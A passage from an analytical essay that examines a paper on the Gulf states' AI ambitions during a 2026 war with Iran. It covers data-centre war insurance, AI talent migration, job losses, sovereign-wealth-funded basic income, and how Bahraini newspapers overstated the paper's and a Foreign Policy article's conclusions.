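These decisions suggest that companies are keeping their options open. None is an outright cancellation or a large new commitment by an American company since March. Alexander gives the example of Zoho, an Indian software company that had been discussing data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. If companies like Zoho let such talks lapse, nobody will announce a cancellation, so a count of cancelled projects would miss much of the damage.

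The Gulf states may find it harder to keep customers than builders. Frederic Schneider, of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs in Doha, told Responsible Statecraft (*Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve*, 2026) that the long-term harm is to the Gulf's reputation as a reliable hub. He is particularly worried about a simultaneous attack on data centres and undersea cables. Customers who lose a data centre normally move their work abroad, but they need the cables to do it. He thinks such an attack could degrade service for weeks or months, but considers a full blackout unlikely.

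### The price of insurance

Insurers put a price on the risk, but they rarely publish what they charge individual data centres. In the spring, AGSI said only that costs "may rise". Standard property policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover or bear the risk themselves.

A modest premium for war insurance could cancel out the Gulf's savings on electricity, one of its main advantages. At Stargate UAE's price, 100 MW of capacity costs $3 billion. If insurance cost 1% of that a year, the owner would pay $30 million annually. A Gulf site of that size with average cooling would save about $27 million a year on electricity compared with an American site that pays 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

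A Gulf government could reassure foreign companies by promising to pay for war damage. The larger sovereign wealth funds could afford it, but the government would have to pay during a war, when it might also be losing oil and gas revenue.

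## Workers: skilled migrants and jobs lost to AI

Data centres need people to build and run them, and in the Gulf most of those people are foreigners who can leave. Human capital, the fourth of Alexander's enablers, covers skilled migrants and the training of citizens. He also counts it as an advantage that AI would take jobs mostly from migrants.

### How many AI specialists has the Gulf gained?

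Alexander's main figure comes from *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), in which the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) counted 208,000 people with AI skills who moved between countries in the year to August 2025. The UAE attracted 6% of them, about 12,500 people, which put it among the top three destinations. Alexander gives Saudi Arabia about 3%, or 6,200 people. The Saudi share can hardly be higher, because BCG does not list the country among its ten leading destinations for AI talent, the smallest of which took about 3%.

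Many of these people are not AI experts in the usual sense. BCG collects public profiles from professional networks and counts graduates who list at least one of 14 skills. These include reinforcement learning, a technique for training advanced models, but also Apache Hadoop, a 2006 tool for processing large data sets. An analyst who moves to a bank in Dubai and lists "data science" counts as much as an engineer who can train a language model.

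The total also depends heavily on the method. BCG's first count implies that about 33,000 such people moved in 2024, and BCG attributes the sixfold rise since then to more people acquiring AI skills. It then revised its method for *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026). Under the new method, about 358,000 people moved in 2024, roughly 11 times the earlier figure, and 315,000 moved in 2025, a 12% fall instead of a sixfold rise. Countries' shares are more reliable than the totals because BCG applies the same method to every country. In the new edition, the UAE is close to overtaking the UK for second place.

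Stanford University's AI Index uses LinkedIn data to measure the net migration of AI specialists (arrivals minus departures). Alexander cites figures for 2024 that rank the UAE third in the world and Saudi Arabia eighth. In 2025 the UAE rose to second, behind Luxembourg, with a net gain of 4.4 AI specialists for every 10,000 LinkedIn members there, against 1.22 for the United States, according to The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026). The UAE has roughly 9 million LinkedIn members and the United States about 240 million, so the UAE had a net gain of around 4,000 specialists, which is impressive for a country of 11 million, and the United States around 29,000.

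The Gulf looks weaker on measures of top researchers. Switzerland and Singapore, both behind the UAE in net migration, have the most AI researchers and developers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. It lists ten places for the most-cited AI papers of 2024, including Singapore but no Gulf state. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia & UAE surge ahead in global AI talent race* reports that the UAE made the top ten for 2021–2023. The UAE therefore has some strong researchers, but probably not many.

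Long-term visas may help the Gulf states keep skilled migrants. Most foreigners in the Gulf can stay only as long as they have a job, but the UAE's Golden Visas and Saudi Arabia's Permanent Residency remove that condition for some. The UAE hopes to attract 100,000 coders and offer them Golden Visas. BCG found that Saudi Arabia had 2.6 skilled arrivals for every departure in 2025, the highest ratio of any major destination. This may be partly because Saudi Arabia began recruiting heavily only recently, so few migrants' contracts have run out. The UAE has been recruiting for longer, and it is now one of the four largest sources of skilled people moving to India, most of them probably Indians going home.

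### A million trainees

The training schemes are much larger than the flow of migrants. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority launched "One Million Saudis in AI" in late 2024 and passed its target within a year. Microsoft aims to train three million people in the kingdom by 2030. That is closer to half of the citizen workforce than to the third Alexander gives, because Saudi Arabia has about 13 million citizens aged 15 or over and roughly half of them work or want to.

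The UAE has run AI summer camps since 2018 and started the "AI for All" programme with Google in October 2025. AI lessons became compulsory at every level of school in the 2025–26 academic year, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ranks among leading global AI hubs in AI Index 2026*. A Gulf government also asked Alexander for advice on an intensive course for cabinet ministers.

A country that trains a million people in a year has to do it mostly through short courses. These can teach an accountant or a civil servant to use AI tools, which is worthwhile, but they don't produce people who can design a model or run a cluster of 100,000 chips. Saudi Arabia's million trainees are therefore evidence that the Gulf will use AI widely, but little evidence of how many experts it has.

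The Gulf may not need many experts for what it mainly wants to build. Even a very large data centre employs only hundreds of people once it is running. Developing models such as ALLaM or Fanar takes more specialised staff, but a good team can be small. Construction needs far more workers, most of whom come from South Asia and don't appear in indexes of AI talent.

### Hiring and migration during the war

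All of these talent figures end before the war, and BCG wrote in June that it was too early to judge the war's effect. In the spring, Alexander had only anecdotes of migrants leaving and reports from technology recruiters of a sharp slump in job listings and applications. His source for the slump is a single Business Insider article from 23 March, and he acknowledges that nobody could yet tell whether it would last.

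The hiring slowdown lasted into the summer. In June, Lacerda (2026) warned employers in *Could a hiring freeze in the Gulf create a talent crisis?* that they could not leave critical posts vacant for long. The same month, MEED (2026) reported in *Iran conflict curbs migrant labour flows to Gulf* that there were early signs of a sharp fall in the number of workers leaving the main sending countries for the Gulf. Nagraj (2026) reported in *Hiring in the UAE 'temporarily' down, but likely to pick up soon* that UAE employers were still cautious in early July, although recruiters continued to look for technology staff.

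Nagraj (2026) reported in October, in *Hiring in the UAE rebounds in third quarter despite uncertainty*, that hiring had recovered across the Gulf in the third quarter and had risen most in the UAE. Energy, strategy and finance were among the leading fields. Some of the rise was probably recruiting that employers had put off in the spring. Still, hiring rose even though the truce collapsed at the start of the quarter. Alexander expected migrants' confidence to depend above all on how the war ended, but employers began hiring again before it ended.

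Reports conflict on workers leaving the Gulf. A June commentary, *The Gulf Is Losing Its Workforce* (2026), describes ships' crews and offshore workers leaving in significant numbers. Around the same time, Husain, Palat and Gajitos (2026) reported in *Being home feels like a big exhale* that families who had left the UAE were moving back because they thought the interim peace would hold. The peace failed about three weeks after their report. By late August most foreign workers had stayed, according to an AFP report in Gulf Times, *'No other option'* (2026).

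These accounts are compatible, because a sailor in the Strait of Hormuz was in much more danger than an office worker in Dubai and had more reason to leave. The fall in new arrivals may also have mattered more than departures. The number of workers in the GCC grew by about 2.3 million a year, from 27.7 million in 2021 to 37.1 million in 2025, according to OER Live's *Number of workers in GCC countries increase from 2021 to 2025*. A halt in arrivals would therefore be a serious loss to a growing economy even if nobody left, and it would slow the construction of data centres.

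The AFP headline is a reason not to read too much into people's decision to stay. Somebody who has borrowed money to get to the Gulf and supports a family in Kerala may have no other option, while an AI engineer usually does. The recruiters' reports show that Gulf employers still want such people, but Alexander's fourth enabler depends on how many of them still want to come. The best evidence of that will be the migration figures for 2026.

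### Who would lose the jobs?

Forecasts of how many jobs AI will eliminate vary widely. Alexander quotes Dario Amodei's warning that half of all junior office jobs could disappear within five years. He also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from August 2025 that 2.5% of American jobs would be at risk if existing uses of AI spread across the economy. American politicians as different as Bernie Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have taken up the issue, and Sanders wants to tax employers who replace people with machines.

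Gulf rulers face less pressure over jobs lost to AI because most workers in their countries are not citizens. Alexander, citing the Gulf Research Center's *GCC: Population employed in the private sector*, reports that migrants hold between 78% of private-sector jobs in Oman and 99% in Qatar. This range may leave out the UAE, which has the Gulf's most advanced AI programme, because a companion table from the center has no UAE figures for 2015 to 2018. The share there is certainly very high too.

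Gulf states still classify foreigners as temporary workers, according to the Migration Policy Institute. If a company in Doha replaces a foreign clerk with software, the clerk normally loses both the job and the right to stay. Qatar's unemployment rate doesn't rise, and its government pays no benefits. Many Gulf states also require private companies to employ a minimum share of citizens, although the IMF notes that they enforce these quotas unevenly. A company near its minimum would have to dismiss migrants first.

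Under this argument, migrants' job losses count as an advantage to the state that hosts them. Alexander accepts that these losses would be painful for the migrants, but his claim that AI's effects on the Gulf are "more clearly net positive" than elsewhere depends on leaving out most of the region's workers. They would be unemployed in India, Egypt or the Philippines instead, and those countries would lose the money that migrants send home. Gulf companies hope to sell AI to some of these countries.

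It also conflicts with the argument that the Gulf attracts skilled workers. Specialists are more likely to settle in a country that lets them stay after a job ends, but the Gulf's advantage in handling unemployment comes from being able to make people leave. Golden Visas solve this problem for the migrants who get them, but the state can't then send those migrants home when they lose their jobs. The UAE is offering these visas to coders, and Alexander writes in his introduction that AI agents have begun to match human coders.

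According to the abstract, AI will help the region move away from low-skilled foreign labour. But today's AI is much better at screen work than at the jobs low-paid migrants do, such as laying bricks, cleaning hotels and looking after children. Replacing these workers would take cheap, capable robots. Until then, the migrants most at risk are accountants, programmers and office staff, who earn more and spend a larger share of their pay locally.

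Their departure would hurt citizens who own flats, shops and schools. Alexander acknowledges that it would dampen demand, but his example of Kuwait shows how large the effect could be. Kuwait would like to reduce migrants from 70% of its population to 30%, and he suggests that AI could help. In a population of 5 million, 70% is 3.5 million migrants, alongside 1.5 million citizens. For those citizens to become 70% of the population, the total would have to fall to

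1.5 million / 0.7 ≈ 2.1 million,

with only about 640,000 migrants. More than four-fifths of them would have to leave, and Kuwaiti businesses would lose over half the country's consumers.

### Citizens' jobs and the money to replace them

AI also threatens citizens' jobs. Many citizens do clerical work for the government, which Alexander lists among the most vulnerable kinds of work. A government can protect them by refusing to dismiss anyone, but then it pays for both the software and the staff and saves little. It could also stop replacing people who retire. That would spare current employees but leave fewer openings for young citizens, who could long hope for a government job after graduating.

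Retraining is one answer to job losses from AI, and the mass courses make more sense for this than for producing AI experts. The other is a basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, which Ali Al-Salim proposed for Kuwait in 2020. Alexander thinks that the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait could afford a generous one, but he describes the wealth of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Bahrain as more modest relative to their populations.

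The table gives a rough idea of the gap. It divides each country's largest sovereign wealth fund by its number of citizens and assumes that the fund can pay out 3% a year without shrinking.

| Country | Citizens, approximate | Fund assets per citizen | Yearly payment at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 0.4 million | $1.3 million | $39,000 |
| UAE | 1.1 million | $1.1 million | $33,000 |
| Kuwait | 1.6 million | $630,000 | $19,000 |
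| Saudi Arabia | 20 million | $50,000 | $1,500 |
| Bahrain | 0.75 million | $24,000 | $700 |
| Oman | 3 million | $17,000 | $500 |

The figures leave out oil and gas still in the ground, which Alexander includes in his own comparison and which would raise Saudi Arabia's figure in particular. They also treat Abu Dhabi's largest fund as belonging to the whole UAE. But the gap between the states is too wide for better numbers to close. Qatar could replace a salary, while Saudi Arabia could pay its citizens about $125 a month. Most Gulf citizens are Saudi, so the claim that Gulf governments can compensate people who lose their jobs holds for three of the six states but only about one in nine of the region's citizens.

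A basic income on this scale would use up all of the assumed return on the richer states' funds every year, but those funds are already investing in AI and may also have to support government budgets during the war.

### What oil companies and governments report

Alexander's last reason for optimism about AI at home is that Gulf institutions are already saving money with it. Saudi Aramco reports that AI produced $1.8 billion of "Technology Realized Value" in 2024. The company has identified 442 uses for AI and put more than 200 into practice. Abu Dhabi's state oil company, Adnoc, reports $500 million of value from AI in 2023. One of the most useful applications is mapping oil and gas reservoirs to help engineers choose better places to drill, since wells are among the industry's main costs.

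Both companies measured their own results, and neither figure is a standard accounting item. "Value" can include lower costs, extra production and avoided breakdowns. To count an avoided breakdown, a company has to estimate what it would have lost without the software, and a generous estimate inflates the reported saving. Alexander's source for Adnoc is a press release announcing a partnership with G42 and its subsidiary Presight, which sell AI to the oil industry. He advises some scepticism about all such claims but thinks there is evidence behind them.

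The amounts are believable partly because they are small for companies of this size. $1.8 billion is 1.7% of Aramco's 2024 profit of about $106 billion, and a modest change in the oil price would affect profit more. Oil companies elsewhere can buy similar software, so the Gulf's advantage here is having a very large oil industry to use it in.

State oil companies also employ many citizens. Most of Aramco's staff are Saudi, so if its future savings come from a smaller workforce, Saudis will lose some of the country's best jobs. The oil companies and ministries have adopted AI fastest in the Gulf, and they are also where job cuts are hardest to limit to migrants.

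The evidence on governments' use of AI so far is mostly about projects and budgets. The Dubai Center for AI has identified 183 possible uses and launched 75 pilot projects, including chatbots for official paperwork and faster customs checks. Abu Dhabi plans to spend $3.5 billion on digital government between 2025 and 2027 and to introduce 200 AI systems. Permits that used to require queuing at several offices will probably become easier to get, but these figures don't show how much time or money AI has saved.

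The broadest estimate comes from the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, who told a summit in Dubai in February, before the war, that AI could raise the GCC's non-oil output by up to 2.8%. Non-oil activity makes up roughly 70% of the GCC's $2.4 trillion economy, so AI would add at most about $47 billion a year. The gap between the IMF's prewar and October forecasts for the GCC's 2026 output is about $220 billion, more than four times as much.

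## Bahrain's place in the argument and how the press reported it

Bahrain is the smallest Gulf state, an island country of about 1.6 million people, roughly half of them citizens. Alexander mentions it only briefly, but it became the main subject of what seems to be the only English or Arabic press report on his paper. The Gulf Daily News (GDN), an English-language newspaper in Bahrain, reported in May that one of the key findings of Alexander's paper was that Bahrain and its neighbours remained well placed in AI despite the Iranian attacks.

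### How a finding about the Gulf became one about Bahrain

GDN's reporter evidently worked from the paper itself, because the article repeats Alexander's misspelling "proritisation". But the article's opening sentence combines the "major role" from his abstract with "remains" from his conclusion, and puts Bahrain at the front. In the abstract, Alexander writes that the GCC countries are "well-positioned to play a major role" in developing and using AI, describing the draft he finished before the war. In the conclusion, which takes the war into account, he writes that the Gulf "remains well-positioned to become a major hub".

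GDN's smaller changes also make Bahrain more prominent. Alexander lists Bahrain last among six countries that together play a major role in AI, while GDN lists it first among six that are "investing heavily". In the text of his paper, Alexander names AI or data centre investments by funds from each of the other five states, but none by a Bahraini fund. He calls Bahrain's cloud policy "an example" of how the Gulf put digital technology first, and GDN changes this to "a key indicator".

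The article goes beyond promotion. It names Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi as the region's leaders in AI and reports that the Gulf states are competing instead of coordinating. It also makes clear that the war has made the business more dangerous, quoting Alexander's warning that data centres are vulnerable military targets and explaining that air defences and underground halls would raise costs.

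GDN mentions attacks on data centres "across the region" but does not say that Iran had already disabled Bahrain's best-known ones. It mentions Amazon Web Services once, as the company that Bahrain attracted in 2019. Alexander records two disruptions to Amazon Web Services in Bahrain in March, and the company's whole Bahrain region had been down for more than a month when GDN's article appeared.

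GDN's article also leaves out Alexander's forecast of a sizeable Bahraini deficit, his description of the country's wealth as modest, and his view that its AI effort is less substantial than those of the three leaders. It does not mention that he wrote most of the paper before the war, or that the Baker Institute had not put it through editorial review. But it also omits the fact most flattering to Bahrain, its 22nd place in IMD's competitiveness ranking, so the omissions are as likely to be due to haste or lack of space as to a deliberate choice of good news.

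### Training, a law and a joint strategy

GDN adds three pieces of local news that are not in the paper. The first is that Tamkeen, Bahrain's state labour fund, plans to train 50,000 Bahrainis in AI skills by 2030. That is about one citizen in 15, compared with about one in 20 for the Saudi scheme, in which a million Saudis took part. But Saudi Arabia reached its target within a year, and Bahrain has allowed about five.

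The second is a law to regulate AI, which GDN describes as "Shura Council-approved" and dates to April 2024. The Shura Council is the upper house of Bahrain's parliament, and the king appoints its members. For a bill to become law, the elected lower house must also pass it and the king must ratify it.

The 2024 text appears to have been at an even earlier stage, as a proposal from the council's own members. Under Bahrain's constitution, a chamber that accepts such a proposal sends it to the government, which drafts a bill and submits it to the lower house. GDN reports none of these steps. Bahrain may have been among the first in the region to introduce AI legislation, as GDN claims, but the article gives no reason to think that companies there have to obey such a law today.

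The third addition is that Bahraini parliamentarians called in April for a unified Gulf strategy on AI, covering education, governance, ethics, innovation and partnerships with private companies. The idea resembles Soliman's proposal for shared Gulf infrastructure, which Alexander cites while noting that nothing like it is under way. GDN comments that a joint strategy would let the Gulf states pool their surplus capital.

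Bahrain has very little surplus capital for such a pool. Its sovereign wealth fund has about $18 billion, less than 0.5 per cent of the $5 trillion the Gulf funds hold together. If Bahrain spent the entire fund on data centres at Stargate UAE's price, it would get 600 MW. In 2018 it needed a $10 billion pledge from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait to stay solvent. Bahrain would therefore gain more from pooling than almost any other member, which explains why the idea appeals to its government, but Abu Dhabi has little reason to agree.

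### Does Bahrain have the seven enablers?

The Gulf's enormous savings belong to Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar, and Bahrain doesn't share in them. Because the region's advantages may not hold for every state in it, the table applies Alexander's seven enablers to Bahrain alone.

| Enabler | Bahrain's position |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Early to adopt cloud computing, but has no national AI company like G42 or HUMAIN |
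| Capital | A fund of about $18 billion and a sizeable deficit forecast for 2026 |
| Energy | Has its own gas, but far less than Qatar or Saudi Arabia |
| Human capital | Plans to train 50,000 citizens by 2030 |
| Geography | Inside the Strait of Hormuz and a little over 200 km from Iran |
| Business environment | 22nd of 69 economies, ahead of Oman and Kuwait |
| International relationships | A close US ally, but buyers still need a licence for advanced chips |

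Bahrain does best on leadership and business environment. Its 2017 "Cloud First" policy directed government bodies to consider cloud services before buying their own computers. Alexander credits the policy with helping to bring in AWS, which opened its Bahrain region in July 2019. He calls this the Gulf's first hyperscale data centre, but Microsoft had opened cloud regions in Dubai and Abu Dhabi a few weeks earlier. Attracting AWS was still a success for a country with so little money, and AWS did not open a region in the UAE until 2022.

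In 2018 Bahrain also passed a law that let foreign customers store data there under their own countries' laws. This arrangement was an early form of the data embassy that G42 began offering this year. Neither Alexander nor GDN mentions the law, although it is better evidence of Bahraini foresight than much of what they mention.

Bahrain adopted cloud computing early but has not become a large producer of AI. At the end of 2024, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had about 90% of the Gulf's data centre capacity, leaving roughly 100 MW for Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman together. The two largest expansion plans, which total 11.6 GW, are in Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia. If both governments built everything they have announced, Alexander's thesis would prove correct even if Bahrain added no new chips.

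Bahrain could still benefit as a customer. Its banks and ministries can use AI that runs in Saudi Arabia or Europe, and a small country may be wise to rent computing capacity instead of competing with its neighbours to build it. But Bahrain would then be using another country's hub, which is a more modest prospect than the one in GDN's opening sentence.

### Bahrain since the spring

The war has damaged Bahrain's strongest claim to a place in the argument. AGSI attributes the failure of AWS's Bahrain region in April to a further strike. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026) reports that on 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced they had targeted AWS in Bahrain again. The announcement shows that Iran still considered the site worth attacking more than three months after the region went out of service, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rebuild it. Because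 it came from the attacker, it doesn't prove that anything was hit.

In September AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had kept only in Bahrain. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent. Cabral (2026) reported in The National, in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*, that AWS has nine zones in the Middle East. The losses affected four of them, three in Bahrain and one in the UAE whose data AWS also could not restore.

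All customers lost a convenient location, and those without copies elsewhere also lost their files. There may be few of the latter, since AWS had spent months urging everyone to leave. Even so, Bahrain will find the loss hard to explain, because it had promoted itself as a safe place for other people's data. It also depended heavily on Amazon, whose arrival had made its reputation in cloud computing, while the UAE still has other large providers, including Microsoft and Oracle. AWS plans its next update on the region for early 2027, so Bahrain will not know before then whether the company means to rebuild.

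The government would struggle to pay for a replacement. Its debt already exceeded the country's annual output before the war, which has since caused a deep recession. AGSI argues that Bahrain is particularly exposed to Iranian retaliation because it hosts the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and signed the Abraham Accords. Much of Bahrain's non-oil economy relies on safe shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so diversifying away from oil has not made the country resilient.

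That complicates one of the arguments GDN repeats, that AI supports the Gulf's plans to diversify. Cloud computing was supposed to help make Bahrain less dependent on oil, yet the same war hit both industries. A new industry reduces a country's risk only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the old one. For Bahrain, training people to use AI meets that condition better than building data centres, because people would keep their skills after a drone attack.

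### "Need not" and "will not"

A second Bahraini newspaper, the Arabic-language Al-Bilad, similarly publicized an American publication's view of Gulf AI on 18 July. Its headline translates as "Foreign Policy: Iran's attacks will not disrupt Gulf ambition in artificial intelligence". The story's summary goes further, reporting that Iran *cannot* undermine those ambitions and citing Ukraine's success against Russian strikes.

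The original, Soliman's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions* (2026), was published two days earlier. Foreign Policy summarised it as advice, writing that the Gulf's response to the strikes "should mirror" Kyiv's response to Russian threats against its digital infrastructure. Al-Bilad turned the advice into a forecast, since "will not" predicts an outcome that "need not" leaves dependent on what the Gulf states do.

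Soliman's opening is also more careful than the headline. He attributes the calls to move AI work out of the Gulf to two beliefs: that the region is too unstable for critical infrastructure, and that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory. He writes that both deserve examination but flatly rejects only the second, which leaves open whether a company should put a data centre in the Gulf even if it knows how to protect one in a war.

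The comparison with Ukraine is awkward for anyone who wants to reassure investors. Around the time of the 2022 invasion, Ukraine copied government data to clouds abroad. That kept the state running, and Bahrain's ministries could learn from it. But storing data abroad also sends some cloud business abroad, and the Gulf states want to attract that business.

Al-Bilad also gave Soliman's opinion the authority of Foreign Policy by presenting the argument as the conclusion of a long report by the magazine. Foreign Policy has published other views, including Atalan's April article on how cheap drones complicate the Gulf's plans. GDN similarly gave Alexander's judgement the authority of the institution that published it, though to a lesser degree, by calling it a finding.

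Three days after Al-Bilad's headline appeared, the Revolutionary Guards announced their new attack on AWS in Bahrain. The announcement makes the headline less convincing but doesn't disprove it, because the headline was about ambition, and Gulf governments can want an AI industry even if they lose data centres.

A reader in Bahrain could come away from the two articles more confident than the analysts whose work they reported. The reason is unclear. Reporters Without Borders has long ranked Bahrain near the bottom of its press freedom index, so editors may have been cautious about reporting wartime damage at home. But newspapers everywhere look for a local angle, and headlines often drop qualifications. Al-Bilad's website also carried news that week of the official committee dealing with the attacks' effects on Bahrain, so the newspaper wasn't hiding the attacks in general.

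Two articles from one small country are also weak evidence about the Gulf press, let alone Arabic-language coverage as a whole. The National, which is based in Abu Dhabi, has published both kinds of story. In June it reported on the forum that Combs covered, under a headline in which tech experts called the UAE's AI plans "unaffected" by Iran. In September it reported AWS's failure in Bahrain prominently, and stated just below the headline that one of the UAE's own zones was beyond repair.

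Other outlets covering the region were gloomier than the Bahraini newspapers. Four days after Al-Bilad's story, the Washington-based Arabic outlet Alhurra published a story headlined "The war with Iran threatens the AI boom in the Gulf". The New Arab, based in London, reported that investment in Gulf data centres was now under threat.

EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* took a position between the two. It reported that the war had exposed weaknesses, including the computer industry's reliance on Saudi petrochemicals for some materials, but that investors were still backing more than $80 billion of data centres in the region. This position is close to Alexander's, and EnterpriseAM applied it to the GCC without singling out Bahrain.
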